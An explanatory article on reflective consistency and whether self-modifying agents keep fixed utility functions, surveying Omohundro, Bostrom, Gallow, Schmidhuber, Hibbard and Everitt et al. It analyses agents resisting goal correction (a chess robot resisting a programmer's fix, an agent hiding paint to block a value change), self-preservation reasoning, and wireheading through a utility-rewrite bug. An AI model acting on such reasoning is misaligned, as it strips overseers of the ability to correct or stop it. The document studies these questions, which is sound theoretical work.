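# Reflective consistency and whether self-modifying agents would keep fixed preferences

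## What does reflective consistency mean?

Reflective consistency is a concept from decision theory and the theory of artificial agents. It concerns agents that can choose what they will become. An agent here is anything that chooses actions based on its goals and beliefs, such as a person or a program that trades shares. Textbook agents mostly choose among outside options, such as which bet to take. An agent that can rewrite its own program can also change the part that determines what it pursues, which raises the question of whether it would.

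The argument that self-modifying agents would keep their preferences goes back at least to the computer scientists Jürgen Schmidhuber, in 2007, and Stephen Omohundro, in 2008, according to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018). Much of the vocabulary comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who was using "reflective consistency" by 2010 as a test for theories of rational choice.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that self-modification requires almost no special design. Any agent that is part of the world it acts on, and has versatile enough means of acting, can in principle alter its own source code. A robot with a soldering iron, for example, can reach its own circuit boards. Self-modification includes changes to the agent's code, its policy (the rule that maps its observations to actions) and its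 goals, as well as building a successor to act in its place.

For an agent that chooses by consequences, building a successor raises the same question as editing itself. Suppose a program can either overwrite its own file or install a new program on a second machine and then shut down. Either way, the instructions it writes today will affect what the program running tomorrow does. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) make this equivalence explicit by dividing an agent into "agent-moments", each of which makes a single decision. One agent-moment trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the chance. The definition is the same whether the second moment is the agent's own later self, a machine it has built or a stranger. It must specify which modifications are available, because an agent may not want to make any of the available changes but still want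 one that is unavailable.

### Utility and goals

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, or each possible history of the world, with higher numbers for those the agent prefers. When the agent is unsure what an act will lead to, it calculates the act's expected utility, which is the average of the possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by how probable the agent thinks each outcome is.

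The standard example in this literature is an agent whose utility is the number of paperclips that exist. Suppose the agent can buy a new machine. It thinks there is a 75% chance that the machine will run well and make 100 paperclips, and a 25% chance that it will jam after 20. The expected utility of buying is 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 20 = 80, while the old machine would make 70 for certain. An agent that maximises expected utility buys the new machine and accepts a one-in-four chance of ending up with fewer paperclips. It can decide whether to adopt a new version of itself in the same way, by estimating what each candidate would go on to do, and with what probability, and comparing the expected numbers of paperclips.

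A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. *Separability*, a chapter of lecture notes on decision theory, gives the example of a person with just two basic desires, to be rich and to be famous. Once we know whether they are rich and whether they are famous, nothing else affects their utility. They may want other things, such as a Hollywood agent, but only as a means, so those are instrumental goals. Some instrumental goals help with nearly any final goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) lists self-preservation, control over one's surroundings, knowledge and self-improvement. Much of the debate is about whether keeping one's final goals belongs on that list.

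### Consistency and stability

An agent "approves" of a successor if its present way of deciding would allow it to build that successor. A property is reflectively consistent if an agent with the property would approve of a successor that also has it. A property is reflectively stable if an agent with the property would approve *only* of successors that also have it. Stability is the stronger condition, since an agent with a property that is consistent but not stable might also approve of successors that lack it.

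Both properties apply to particular features of an agent, not to the agent as a whole. Yudkowsky's *Reflective stability* defines an agent as stable "in some regard" if it will construct only successors that think as it does in that regard. The paperclip agent would willingly replace a slow planning algorithm with a fast one, so planning slowly is not a stable feature of it. Valuing only paperclips is stable, at least in ordinary circumstances, because a successor with other interests would make fewer paperclips. Some features fail even the weaker test. The best-known example is causal decision theory, the rule of choosing the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility, which in certain situations recommends its own replacement.

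Whether an agent keeps one feature can also depend on its other features. An agent might have good reason to keep a safeguard under its current way of reasoning, but drop it after changing how it reasons. Demski and colleagues therefore doubt that a desirable property will usually persist in isolation, and they prefer to study whole designs. They call persistence "tiling", after the way a pattern repeats across a floor. The agent approves of a successor of its own kind, which approves of the next, and so on without limit.

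### The satisficer

Satisficing is the standard example of a property that is consistent without being stable. A maximiser looks for the plan with the highest expected utility. A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a threshold, and does nothing if no plan reaches it. Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) gives the example of a satisficer whose utility is the number of paperclips it makes and whose threshold is 9. Being 90% sure that it has made ten is enough, since 0.9 × 10 = 9.

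Suppose this agent considers handing over to a successor, and one candidate is another satisficer with the same threshold. That successor will act only on plans worth at least 9, so if the original agent expects it to find one, handing over is also a plan worth at least 9. The original agent therefore approves the handover, so satisficing is reflectively consistent.

The other candidate is a maximiser with the same utility function. It will pick the best plan available, which is worth at least as much as any plan the satisficer would accept. So if the satisficing successor meets the threshold, the maximising one does too. The original agent's rule does not distinguish between a plan worth 9 and a plan worth 9 million, so it may build either successor. Satisficing is therefore not reflectively stable.

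The "want" in Armstrong's title is a stronger claim than "may", and readers of his essay challenged him on it. A satisficer that already expects to reach its threshold gains nothing by changing. Armstrong argues that satisficers do have a reason to become maximisers, partly because it is convenient. When a good strategy is complicated and self-modification is easy, the simplest way for a satisficer to reach its threshold is to turn into a maximiser and let that maximiser work out the strategy. He makes an exception for worlds where other agents punish maximisers.

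A commenter, BruceyB, supplied a case in which the satisficer has to change. Sally the satisficer, again with a threshold of 9 paperclips, goes on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8. If she wins, she is offered 9, and if she turns that down she gets 10. As a satisficer, she would take the 9 because it meets her threshold, so her expected utility is ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is too low. As a maximiser, she would hold out for the 10, and her expected utility would be ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. That meets her threshold, so she rewrites herself as a maximiser. Satisficing is therefore not even consistent in this game, which shows that whether a property is consistent can depend on the situation as well as on the agent. It also depends on how Sally plans. If she could choose her whole strategy before the toss and stick to it, she would resolve to refuse the 9 and would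 not need to rewrite herself.

Another objection in the same discussion concerns the definition. Suppose the limit is part of the utility function, so that the agent values paperclips up to nine and is indifferent to any more. Suppose also that this agent and Armstrong's satisficer are each offered a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips. The expected yield is ten paperclips, so Armstrong's satisficer finds the gamble acceptable. The capped agent values the gamble at almost nothing and would much rather have nine paperclips for certain. An ordinary paperclip maximiser would choose the gamble over the nine, so the capped agent would consider it a poor successor. Armstrong replied that the capped agent is already a maximiser, but of a different quantity, and the two sides eventually agreed that they differed over a word. The two kinds of limit still differ in substance. An agent has no reason to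 preserve a limit on how it *chooses*, but it does have a reason to preserve a limit on what it *values*, at least where a successor without that limit would take risks that the agent rejects.

### Many goals approve of themselves

If an agent that values only paperclips would keep valuing only paperclips, an agent that values only staples would presumably keep valuing only staples. *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, uses that term for cases where a self-modifying agent could have any of several properties and would want to keep whichever one it had. Utility functions are the main example. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill, and the paperclip maximiser would refuse one that made it want peace.

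An agent's approval of its own goal is therefore no evidence that the goal is good, since goals we would call terrible pass the same test as goals we would call admirable. An agent does have a reason to correct false beliefs and weak skills, such as a misunderstanding of general relativity or poor poker play, because they get in the way of whatever it wants. We can expect such faults to shrink as the agent gets better at improving itself. By contrast, wanting paperclips instead of eudaimonia (the Greek term for a flourishing life) "is not self-correcting", in Arbital's words, because the agent sees nothing to correct.

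The same goes for any concept whose meaning depends on what one cares about. Arbital's *Humean degree of freedom* gives the example of asking an agent to report any "important" effects of a plan. Which effects are important depends on the preferences of whoever is asking, and an agent could know all of physics without knowing those preferences. The name refers to David Hume's view that reason alone does not settle what to want. Decision rules and prior probabilities (the degrees of belief an agent starts from before seeing any evidence) may be further cases, since an agent with an odd prior will by default build successors with the same prior.

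People who check their own values also run into a version of this. Philosophers use "reflective equilibrium" for the state someone reaches by adjusting general principles and particular judgements until they fit together. *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* objects that we stop this process when our morality is consistent with itself, so a mistake at the start can lead us to a position that is consistent but wrong.

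A decision theory that recommends switching to another is "in some sense inconsistent", as Demski and colleagues put it, and that counts against it. A theory that recommends itself avoids this objection, but that isn't a reason to prefer it, since its rivals may recommend themselves too.

### What "static" covers

Preferences are static when a single utility function describes them at every time. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) divides a self-modifying learner into five parts: the hypotheses it can represent, the algorithm that updates them, the layer that decides which edits to accept, its memory, and the interface through which it receives reward or utility. An agent could overhaul the first four, changing its beliefs, plans and subgoals, and leave the fifth untouched. The paperclip maximiser might spend one decade buying steel and the next lobbying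 against a steel tariff without any change in what it values. The utility numbers can also change to some extent without changing the agent's preferences. For example, doubling every utility and adding three preserves its ranking of all gambles.

A fixed utility function can also depend on dates. For example, an agent might want a wall to be blue until the end of 2029 and green from then on. We can write its utility as the number of blue days before 1 January 2030 plus the number of green days from that date on. The agent will repaint the wall on New Year's Day, but its preferences will stay the same, because it uses the same function to rank histories before and after.

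One agent has always wanted the wall to be blue until New Year's Day and green afterwards. Another wants it blue forever, but a quirk in its program will make it want green forever from New Year's Day. If that change happens, both agents do the same thing on New Year's Day, but they act differently in December. The first buys green paint, while the second, if it foresees the change, has a reason to hide the green paint or repair the quirk. Only the second agent's preferences change over time. An observer who sees only behaviour may need to watch how an agent prepares for a change to tell which kind it is.

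### Would, ought and could

Discussions of goal preservation often run together three questions that can have different answers.

One question is whether an agent *would* keep its utility function if it could replace it. This requires predicting what the agent would do, and the answer depends on how the agent is built, particularly whether it foresees the effects of a rewrite and which utility function it uses to judge them.

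Whether an agent *ought* to keep its utility function depends on the standard applied, which may be rational or moral. *Bounded Rationality*, from the same lecture notes as the rich-and-famous example, leaves open whether a theory of rational choice should constrain how basic desires change over time, and notes that different answers yield different models. By a moral standard, most of us would say that a paperclip maximiser ought to care about something else, and we could say so while granting that it makes no error of reasoning when it declines to.

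A second question is whether an agent that wanted to keep its utility function through a series of rewrites could do so. Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default* distinguishes this from the first question. To want stable preferences, an agent need only choose by consequences and understand how its code relates to what happens in the world, but keeping them also takes skill at self-modification, perhaps a great deal of it. An agent without that skill might see many ways to make itself more capable and not know which would preserve its goals. It would then have to turn down useful improvements or risk creating a successor with different goals.

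## Why would an agent refuse to change what it wants?

The usual answer is that an agent that stops wanting something will probably stop bringing it about. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. He called this a "drive", meaning a tendency that will be present unless explicitly counteracted.

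### From having a goal to keeping it

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference talk, Omohundro (2009) defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish some goal. Some of those actions change the system's own software or hardware, and their effects last. A faster algorithm helps with everything the system does from then on, but a change that subtly alters its goals could make it behave badly, by its present standards, for the rest of its existence. The system therefore has a reason, he argues, to study its own workings before it changes them. It also has a reason to state its goals explicitly, because its future versions will modify themselves too, and it wants those changes to serve its present goals.

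In Omohundro's example, a malicious arsonist changes a book-loving agent's goal to burning books. The agent then uses all its abilities against its original goal, which is worse than neglecting it.

The standard short form of the argument comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). An agent that keeps its present final goals is more likely to act on them in the future, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to them. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity, and it applies only to final goals, not to subgoals. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological tug, whereas most people have good instrumental reasons to file their tax returns but wouldn't normally be said to have a drive to do it.

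Gandhi refuses the murder pill for the same reason. In Arbital's account, he objects because more people would be murdered if he took it, so he can refuse without any special attachment to his own character.

A paperclip machine can do the same calculation with numbers. Suppose it makes 100 paperclips a day for 10 days and cares only about the total. At the end of day 1, someone offers to rewrite it to want staples instead. The total will be 1,000 paperclips if it refuses and 100 if it accepts. It refuses because accepting would mean 900 fewer paperclips, even though the calculation assigns no value to the goal itself.

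The goal that an agent protects may not be the one its designers intended. Omohundro describes a chess robot with an internal register that counts its wins. The robot has a reason to play chess if its utility function refers to real games, but if the function refers to the number in the register, it can increase that number without playing. The argument that agents protect their goals implies that this robot would also resist a programmer who tried to correct the mistake.

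### What the argument assumes

The argument assumes that the agent cares about the future, foresees what the change will do, judges the result by its present goal, and expects its later self to affect the outcome. If any of these assumptions is false, the agent may decide differently.

Suppose the machine cares only about paperclips made on day 1. When the offer arrives that evening, it gets 100 paperclips that day whether it accepts or refuses, so it has no reason to refuse. It would accept if doing so produced even one extra paperclip before midnight.

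An agent can refuse a change to its goal only if it foresees the change. Suppose an update would raise the machine's output to 110 paperclips a day but would also replace its goal, and the machine doesn't know about the second effect. It expects 100 + 9 × 110 = 1,090 paperclips, so it installs the update and ends up with 100.

A machine that suspects the problem might still install the update. If it thinks the update has a 5% chance of replacing its goal, it expects 100 + 0.95 × 990 = 1,040.5 paperclips from installing it, which is more than the 1,000 it expects from refusing. It should refuse only if it thinks the chance is greater than 1 in 11. An agent that cares only about paperclips will therefore accept some risk of ceasing to care about them if the improvement is large enough.

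The premise that an agent judges changes by its present goal is more contentious. Theorists call an agent "realistic" if it foresees how self-modification will change its behaviour and judges the result by its current utility function, and "hedonistic" if it judges each future moment by the utility function it will have then. Suppose the rewritten machine could make 200 staples a day. A hedonistic machine would count the 100 paperclips it has already made and the 1,800 staples to come, for a total of 1,900, and accept the rewrite. A realistic machine would give the staples no value and refuse. The formal proofs of goal preservation depend on this difference, and some philosophers reject the conclusion altogether. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

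Finally, the later self's actions must affect how far the original goal is achieved. Suppose the factory's owner would install an equally good paperclip machine one day after the rewrite. Accepting would then lose only one day's output, leaving 900 paperclips instead of 1,000. If the replacement could start immediately, nothing would be lost. An agent therefore has less to lose by abandoning its goal when many capable others share it. The loss is greater if the agent would then work against its old goal. For example, if the rewritten machine would melt down the first day's paperclips to make staples, and no replacement were installed, no paperclips would be left.

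### Goals and survival

Bostrom considers goal-content integrity "in a sense even more fundamental than survival" as an instrumental goal. Survival may seem more fundamental to people, he notes, because it is usually one of their final goals. A software agent need not have that final goal, and if it can switch bodies or copy itself exactly, it may have little reason to care about any particular copy.

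Suppose the paperclip machine must either continue with a new goal of making staples or let its owner scrap it and install another paperclip machine. There will be 100 paperclips if it continues and 1,000 if the owner replaces it. If the replacement makes 110 a day, there will be 1,090, so the machine would prefer to be scrapped even if it could keep its present goal.

Bostrom imagines software agents that swap memories, download skills and redesign their own personalities. It may be hard to say where one agent ends and another begins, and for some purposes it might be better to tell them apart by their final values than by their bodies or memories. For such agents, keeping the same goals would be a key part of survival.

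Survival matters more to an agent that doubts others share its goal. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, expects that even systems with many copies will usually want to preserve themselves, because each will be surer of its own commitment to its utility function than of the others'. Suppose the machine is only 80% sure that the faster replacement wants paperclips, and expects none from it otherwise. Handing over is then worth 100 + 0.8 × 990 = 892 paperclips, less than the 1,000 it would make itself, so it has a reason to stay in operation.

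### The price of a goal

Suppose the offer to rewrite the machine comes with 901 extra paperclips. Accepting now leads to 100 + 901 = 1,001 paperclips, compared with 1,000 for refusing, so the machine accepts. With 899 extra paperclips, it would refuse. The argument therefore implies that an agent will give up its goal if the offer adds more, by the agent's present standards, than it expects to lose by giving up the goal.

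The number of paperclips needed to persuade the machine depends on when the offer is made and how drastic the rewrite is. By the end of day 9, the machine has only 100 paperclips left to lose, so an offer of 101 would be enough. If the rewrite instead made it divide its time equally between paperclips and staples after day 1, it would still make 550 paperclips in total, and any offer above 450 would persuade it.

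Whatever the agent is offered in exchange for the change must be something it already values, and must not depend on the changed agent's cooperation. Boxes of finished paperclips would work, but wire for 5,000 paperclips would not if the rewritten machine would use it to make staples.

Omohundro describes similar bargains. His chess robot would resist being made to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. But a very poor system might accept payment to adopt the goal of promoting a marketer's products, and one defeated in war would prefer a change that preserved some of its goals to complete destruction. The paperclip machine would also accept a change if the owner threatened to scrap it without a replacement, because dividing its time would produce 550 paperclips, while being scrapped would leave 100. Omohundro and Bostrom also discuss cases in which the change itself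 is useful, for instance because it makes an agent's promises credible.

The loss an agent expects from a goal change also limits what it will give up to prevent one. If there is a 10% chance that someone will secretly rewrite the machine after day 1, preventing this is worth at most 0.1 × 900 = 90 paperclips. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, an early draft, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow warns against inferring that an agent will pursue something because it would be useful to have. He writes that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, given the time it would take and the chance of failure. Similarly, an agent can benefit from keeping its goal and still decide that a particular defence requires giving up too much.

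### Selling a goal in instalments

An agent that would refuse a large change might accept a series of small ones. Suppose Gandhi wants as few people as possible to die, and at first considers a death at his own hands exactly as bad as a death from famine. Someone offers him three pills, one after another. Each pill comes with enough grain to save 6 people from starving, but it also halves the weight he gives to the deaths he causes. He would go on to kill 2 people if he stopped after one pill, 10 after two, and 22 after all three.

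| Pill | Lives saved by the grain | Additional killings | Weight he gives each killing when he decides | Net benefit as he sees it then | Net benefit by his original values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 2 | 1 | +4 | +4 |
| Second | 6 | 8 | ½ | +2 | −2 |
| Third | 6 | 12 | ¼ | +3 | −6 |

If Gandhi considers each pill separately, he takes all three. Every decision looks good by the values he has when he makes it, but in the end he saves 18 people and kills 22. He would have refused the three pills as a package, because by his original values they add up to a net loss of four lives.

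Gandhi's mistake was to count the two killings the first pill would lead to directly, but not that it would make him willing to take the others. If he had looked ahead, he would have refused the first pill. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), calls this way of planning "sophisticated" choice. The agent works out what its later self will do, takes that as given, and then decides what to do now. Sophisticated choice protects Gandhi from the worst outcome, but because he can't rely on himself to stop after one pill, he also has to give up a plan that would have saved four more lives than it took.

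Committing to a stopping point solves this problem. A "resolute" chooser, in Gallow's terms, picks the best overall plan at the start and sticks to it, even if departing from it later looks better. Gandhi's best plan is to take one pill. But a resolution will help him only if it survives the pill, so it is safer to bind his future self, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast. Gandhi could leave enough grain for three people with a friend who will burn it if he takes a second pill. After the first pill, taking the other two pills would look like a gain of 2 to him, but burning the grain would be a loss of 3, so he would stop.

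Gandhi must set the stopping point before he takes any pills. If he waits until after the first, the pill will already have changed the values he uses to choose, and he will choose to continue.

### Agents with randomly chosen desires

The examples of Gandhi and the paperclip machine show that an agent can have a reason to keep its goals, but not how common such agents would be, because we picked the goals ourselves. In *AI prediction case study 5*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh make a similar distinction about Omohundro's whole list of drives. They find strong support for the claim that a generic AI design *could* develop these drives, but argue that the claim that it *very likely* would requires further assumptions.

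One such assumption is that an AI would convert its goals into a utility function. Omohundro argues that it would, because an agent without one can be exploited. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles, wasting resources without ending up better off. Armstrong and his co-authors reply that an agent that is exploitable in theory may lose little in practice. They add that an agent that starts without a utility function might consider it dangerous to adopt one, because it could permanently lose any values the function left out. In that case, wanting to preserve its goals would give the agent a reason not to convert them into a utility function.

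Gallow tests the claim about likelihood with decision theory. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, who is instrumentally rational but whose desires we don't know. He treats the utility she gives to each "world", or way things might turn out, as random, and makes three assumptions. The average utility is the same for every world, a world's utility is as likely to be a given amount above that average as below it, and learning her utility for one world doesn't help us predict her utility for another.

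In a one-off decision, these assumptions make Sia equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. A bias towards keeping her desires appears when she has another choice to make afterwards. Suppose she first decides whether to change her desires and then chooses between two prizes, A and B. If she changes her desires, she will choose A.

If Sia cares only about the prize, she never has a reason to change her preferences. If she prefers B, changing them would make her choose the wrong prize. If she prefers A, she gets A whether or not she changes them, so she is indifferent.

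Gallow also allows her to care about whether her desires change. She can then bring about three outcomes: keeping her desires and getting A, keeping them and getting B, or changing them and getting A. If she keeps her desires, she can choose the better of the first two, so she will change them only if she likes the third outcome more than both of the others. Gallow concludes that she is more than 50% likely to keep her desires. If we also assume that all three values come from the same continuous distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so the probability of keeping them is two in three, and a third of randomly generated agents would rather change what they want.

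A point from a commenter on Gallow's draft helps explain this result. Even if any two complete plans are equally likely to be preferred, most of the best plans may still begin with the same step. The commenter had in mind steps such as improving one's technology, but the point also applies to keeping one's desires. Two of Sia's three plans begin that way. If there were nine prizes, and a changed Sia would always choose the same one, nine of her ten plans would begin with keeping her desires. On the added assumption, she would then keep them 90% of the time. The strength of the bias therefore depends on how many options her present desires would let her choose between.

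Gallow assigns probabilities to Sia's desires but not to the decisions she might face, so he claims only that keeping her desires is more likely than changing them in "a great many decisions". Some decisions favor changing them. In one of his examples, Sia's only goal is to press a left-hand button as often as possible, but pressing it makes her want only to press the right-hand one, and pressing that one restores her original goal. To protect her original goal, she would have to never press the left button, whereas if she lets her goals alternate, she will press it five times in ten turns.

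The assumption that Sia's desires are random is also substantial. Gallow's conditions make the state of her own desires as likely to matter to her as anything else in the world. Designers who wanted paperclips would have little reason to build a machine that also cared about the state of its own desires. For a machine that cares only about paperclips, the simpler version of Gallow's decision is a better model, and in that version changing its desires is never strictly better than keeping them.

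Gallow considers desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list of instrumental goals. He finds no comparable general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, new technology or acquiring resources. For example, suppose Sia, an agent with random desires, can take a safe option that ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. If she is resolute, meaning that she sticks to her plans, then all else equal she is much more likely to play, because most of her possible plans begin with playing.

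## Which agents can be proved to keep their utility function?

The paperclip machine refuses a rewrite because it predicts the outcome and judges it by the number of paperclips produced. Several theorists have proved theorems about idealised agents that reason this way. Each theorem applies only to agents that evaluate rewrites by a particular rule, and changing that rule can reverse the conclusion.

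### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The program is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed formal statements that refer to themselves.

The program has two parts that run in parallel. One interacts with the outside world and can start out as any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's initial code, the designers' assumptions about the environment, and the utility function. In Schmidhuber's main example, utility is the machine's expected total reward over the rest of its life, allowing for the time it spends on computation. The proof searcher looks for a rewrite and a proof that running it now has higher expected utility than leaving the code alone and searching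 further. Once it finds both, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher.

Suppose the machine has found a rewrite that would bring its expected reward to 100. If searching further is worth 110, even after accounting for the time and resources the search uses, switching now isn't better. A machine with true axioms can't prove a false statement, so it keeps searching. If searching further is worth only 95, the machine can switch as soon as it proves that switching now is better. Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem generalizes this to any rewrite that passes the same proof test. If the axioms are consistent, making the rewrite is better than waiting for the searcher to produce another. The machine doesn't need to calculate either value exactly. It might prove, for example, that doubling the speed of a subroutine will save more time than it takes to install the change.

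A Gödel machine's utility function is part of its code, so the machine can rewrite it, but only if it can prove that the new function is better according to the old one. A machine that values paperclips could start valuing staples only after proving that this would lead to more paperclips. Such proofs may exist, for instance when someone offers enough finished paperclips in exchange for the switch, so the rule does not make the goal permanent.

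Schmidhuber also describes a relaxed rule that requires the machine to prove only that a rewrite will not make things worse. Unlike the strict rule, it allows the machine to exchange its utility function for one that serves the old goal equally well.

Under either rule, the machine may miss real improvements. Any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a machine with limited time won't find every proof. Finding a proof can be harder still when the rewritten machine also relies on proofs. A machine that finds no proof keeps its original code, including its utility function. Some of its stability therefore comes from the difficulty of proving things, and would remain even if the rewrites it failed to assess were good.

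A Gödel machine can keep its goal while losing its intelligence. Schmidhuber notes that if the machine gets the most reward by repeating one action forever, as fast as possible, it may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

### Hibbard's optimal agent

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, considered an agent that already chooses optimally, leaving out the search for proofs. After each history, the agent chooses the combination of an action and a "policy function" to make the next choice that has the highest expected discounted utility. That function in turn chooses an action and a successor, and so on.

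Hibbard proves by contradiction that this agent never replaces its policy function (Proposition 4). If a different policy function would do strictly better after some history, it would also have to do strictly better after at least one possible next observation. The action and successor it would choose at that point would then have to beat the ones the original would choose. This is impossible because the original always chooses the best combination available.

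The proof assumes that the agent discounts the future at a constant rate, that the environment can neither read nor alter the agent's program, and that the agent replaces its policy function only for a strict improvement. Hibbard defends the last assumption by asking why an agent would go to the effort of modifying itself for no gain. The result depends heavily on this assumption, because an optimal agent can find replacements as good as itself but none better, and the assumption makes it reject them all. Hibbard therefore shows that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. Other policies might be just as good by the same calculation and modify themselves often.

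Hibbard argues that the proposition doesn't prevent the agent from improving its predictions. He says an agent can't recognise a better model of the world by looking ahead with its current one. It has to learn the better model from its past observations, and his framework already includes that kind of learning.

### Three ways to value a rewrite

In 2016, Everitt and colleagues obtained a result that does not depend on how an agent breaks ties. In their model, every action combines a "world action", such as a chess move, with a choice of the policy or utility function that the agent will have at the next step. They deliberately let the agent make any available modification at any time, which exaggerates what a real agent could do. They reasoned that an agent that would not misuse an unlimited ability to rewrite itself would not misuse a limited one either.

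The agent's menu can't contain every policy, because a policy specifies which item to pick from the menu after every possible history, and there are always more such specifications than items. Everitt and colleagues prove that one can always add an optimal policy to the menu, so this limit does not affect their results.

After each action, the agent receives a percept, which is the information the environment sends back. Its utility function gives each step a number between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ < 1 reduces the weight of each later step. The highest possible total, which an agent reaches by getting 1 at every step forever, is therefore 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

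The three kinds of agent differ in how they calculate the value of an action. Let *h* be the history so far and *h′* the history after the next action *a* and the percept that follows. The agent's current utility function and policy are *u* and *π*, and *u⁺* and *π⁺* are the ones that *a* installs. E is the expected value over possible percepts, and V(*π*, *h′*) is the value of following *π* from *h′* onwards.

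- Hedonistic: Q(*h*, *a*) = E[*u⁺*(*h′*) + γV(*π*, *h′*)]
- Ignorant: Q(*h*, *a*) = E[*u*(*h′*) + γV(*π*, *h′*)]
- Realistic: Q(*h*, *a*) = E[*u*(*h′*) + γV(*π⁺*, *h′*)]

The agent calculates V by applying the same formula again at each later step. The ignorant and realistic agents use *u* at every step, while the hedonistic agent uses the utility function it will have at that step. The realistic agent predicts its later actions from the policy it is about to install. The other two predict theirs from their current policy, even if they are about to replace it.

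The calculation is called "ignorant" because it leaves out how a rewrite would change the agent's behaviour, even if the agent knows exactly what that change would be. Agents typically calculate this way when their designers assumed that actions affect only the outside world.

### The chess player

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives rewards for winning. Its designers expect it to look for good moves, but a bug in the interface lets it send a command that changes its utility function to "always 1".

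Suppose the agent has a 0.6 chance of winning at each step, a win is worth 1 and anything else 0, and γ is 0.9. If it keeps its utility function, all three formulas give 0.6 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. Suppose also that the move the agent sends with the command still has a 0.6 chance of winning, but the rewritten player never wins after that because every move looks perfect to it.

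| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of the rewrite | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 | Rewrites its goal |
| Ignorant | 6 | 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.6 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.6 | Keeps its goal |

The hedonistic player counts a 1 at every step, starting with the current one. The ignorant player counts real wins but assumes it will keep playing as well as before. The realistic player also counts real wins and knows there will be none after this step.

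Theorem 14 generalises the first row of the table. For a hedonistic agent, a policy that always installs the "always 1" function is optimal, whatever it does in the world. This is because no step can be worth more than 1, so no policy can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ), and this policy reaches that limit. The theorem would also hold for a hedonistic agent that correctly predicted its later actions. According to Everitt and colleagues, in the worst case such an agent would care only about surviving to enjoy its utility, and might be hard to stop. It might instead not care whether anyone shut it down.

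In Theorem 15, an ignorant agent gives the same value to two policies that differ only in which successor they install at one step. The agent predicts its future actions from its present policy, and neither its percepts nor its utilities depend on which modifications it has made, so it expects the same future in both cases. It is therefore indifferent to whether it damages itself.

The positive result, Theorem 16, is that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later installs will also choose optimally, by the standard of the original utility function, on every history the agent actually reaches. To see why, suppose the agent is about to install a successor that would choose badly after some percept. It could take the same world action but keep its original policy, which would do at least as well after every percept and strictly better after that one. Installing the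 successor therefore has a lower expected value, so an agent that is choosing optimally would not do it. Any successor it does install must be optimal too, and the same argument applies to whatever that successor installs next.

### What the theorem adds

Everitt and colleagues call part of their result "nearly tautological". They measure an agent's performance by the utility it can expect under its original utility function, taking into account the effects of any rewrites. They define a realistic agent as one that maximises this quantity, so its good performance follows almost directly from the definition.

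Theorem 16 goes further than Hibbard's proposition because it covers *all* optimal policies, however the agent breaks ties. Everitt and colleagues point out that Hibbard's result also holds for ignorant agents. The ignorant chess player values both options at 6, so it would keep its goal if it modified itself only for a strict improvement. It would do so only because of this rule about ties, since it sees nothing wrong with the rewrite. The realistic player, by contrast, always values a harmful rewrite less than keeping its goal.

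The theorem guarantees that the agent's choices will stay optimal by its original standard, which is weaker than guaranteeing that it will keep the same utility function. A realistic player could halve the value of a win, which would leave its preferences the same. It could also stop valuing wins altogether and value making certain moves instead. For any policy in the standard model without self-modification, one can write a utility function that gives 1 whenever the latest action is the one that policy would choose, and 0 otherwise. The player could install such a function for its own best policy. If its moves stayed the same, the change would be no worse by its original utility function.

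The theorem therefore allows a realistic agent's final goal to change, as long as the change doesn't affect how well the agent achieves the original goal. Hibbard's rule about ties would prevent this, as would any small loss to the original goal from making the change.

### What the theorem leaves out

Theorem 16 assumes that the agent knows what every modification will do, so it doesn't cover the paperclip machine that installed an update to run faster without knowing it would also replace its goal. Everitt and colleagues hoped that later work would replace this assumption with a general ability to learn what modifications do.

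The guarantee covers only histories that the agent reaches. A chess-playing agent that always opens with the king's pawn might install a successor that would play terribly after opening with the queen's pawn, because that situation will never arise. The proof also requires the agent to assign every possible percept a nonzero probability. If the agent wrongly considered a certain reply by its opponent impossible, it would see no loss in installing a successor that blundered after that reply.

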